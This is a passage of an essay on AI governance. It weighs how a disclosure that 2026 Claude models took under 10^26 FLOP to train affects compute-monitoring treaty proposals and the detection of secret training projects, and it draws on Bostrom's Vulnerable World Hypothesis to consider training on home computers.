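Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train raised the question of whether these plans were already out of date. On 5 December 2026, the day after the statement, backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. As backslashN read Plan A, publishing new algorithms was safe only because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN thought unmonitored clusters would become dangerous quite soon and might already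 be. This reading overstates how much the plan depends on complete monitoring, since its authors expect algorithms to leak to secret projects and allow for the possibility that those projects have many chips.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more narrowly that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause couldn't last as long. The news might mean both that frontier models need less compute than people had thought and that algorithmic advances are easier to make. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

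Nesov's caution seems right. A run of 10^26 FLOP is in the top row of the table of physical signs, where every detection method works well, so the disclosure doesn't show that anyone can train a frontier model on a cluster too small to find.

Overestimating the compute needed to train a dangerous model leaves less time than planned. Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is about a quarter of the earlier one. If planners had overestimated the compute needed by the same factor, each stage at which detection gets harder would come 15 months sooner than they expected if that compute falls 3× a year, or seven months sooner if it falls 10× a year.

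A secret project with 1.5 million H100s could have trained a frontier model on either estimate, so the news changes little about the largest threat that Plan A considers. It matters more for how many smaller projects could do the same. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a larger margin because it bans runs a hundred times smaller than 10^26 FLOP. But if algorithms account for as much recent progress as Anthropic says, that margin may shrink faster than Scher and colleagues assumed.

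### If one home computer were enough

All these plans depend on dangerous training needing more hardware than ordinary people own. In Scher and colleagues' schedule for finding clusters, the entry for a single H100 is "Never". They write that if algorithmic progress continues, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous and watching data centres will no longer be enough. They aren't sure governments could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

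The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this kind of situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without seeing inside. Most balls represent technologies that are useful or only moderately harmful, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials such as glass and metal. Cities could hardly have survived, because a few people among millions would have wanted to use one.

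Bostrom blames three features of the present world: states can't reliably stop people before they act, no one can effectively govern the whole world, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction. He argues that if a black ball is easy to use, every country would need policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who started to prepare an attack.

In the extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials respond to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He also recognised that the system could make tyranny much easier.

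Preventing AI training at home might require less than this, because governments could watch computers instead of people. Manufacturers could build chips that report long training runs or block them. But people would keep using the computers they already had, and the reporting system would need access to private machines in every country.

A system to stop people from training dangerous models on their own computers would also have to work almost perfectly. Suppose 100 million people own a computer that could train such a model, and one in a million of them tries each year. A system that stops 99% of those 100 attempts would still let one through every year. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions that would apply to several thousand researchers, or perhaps tens of thousands. They argue for accepting these restrictions now because the later alternative would be to monitor everyone.
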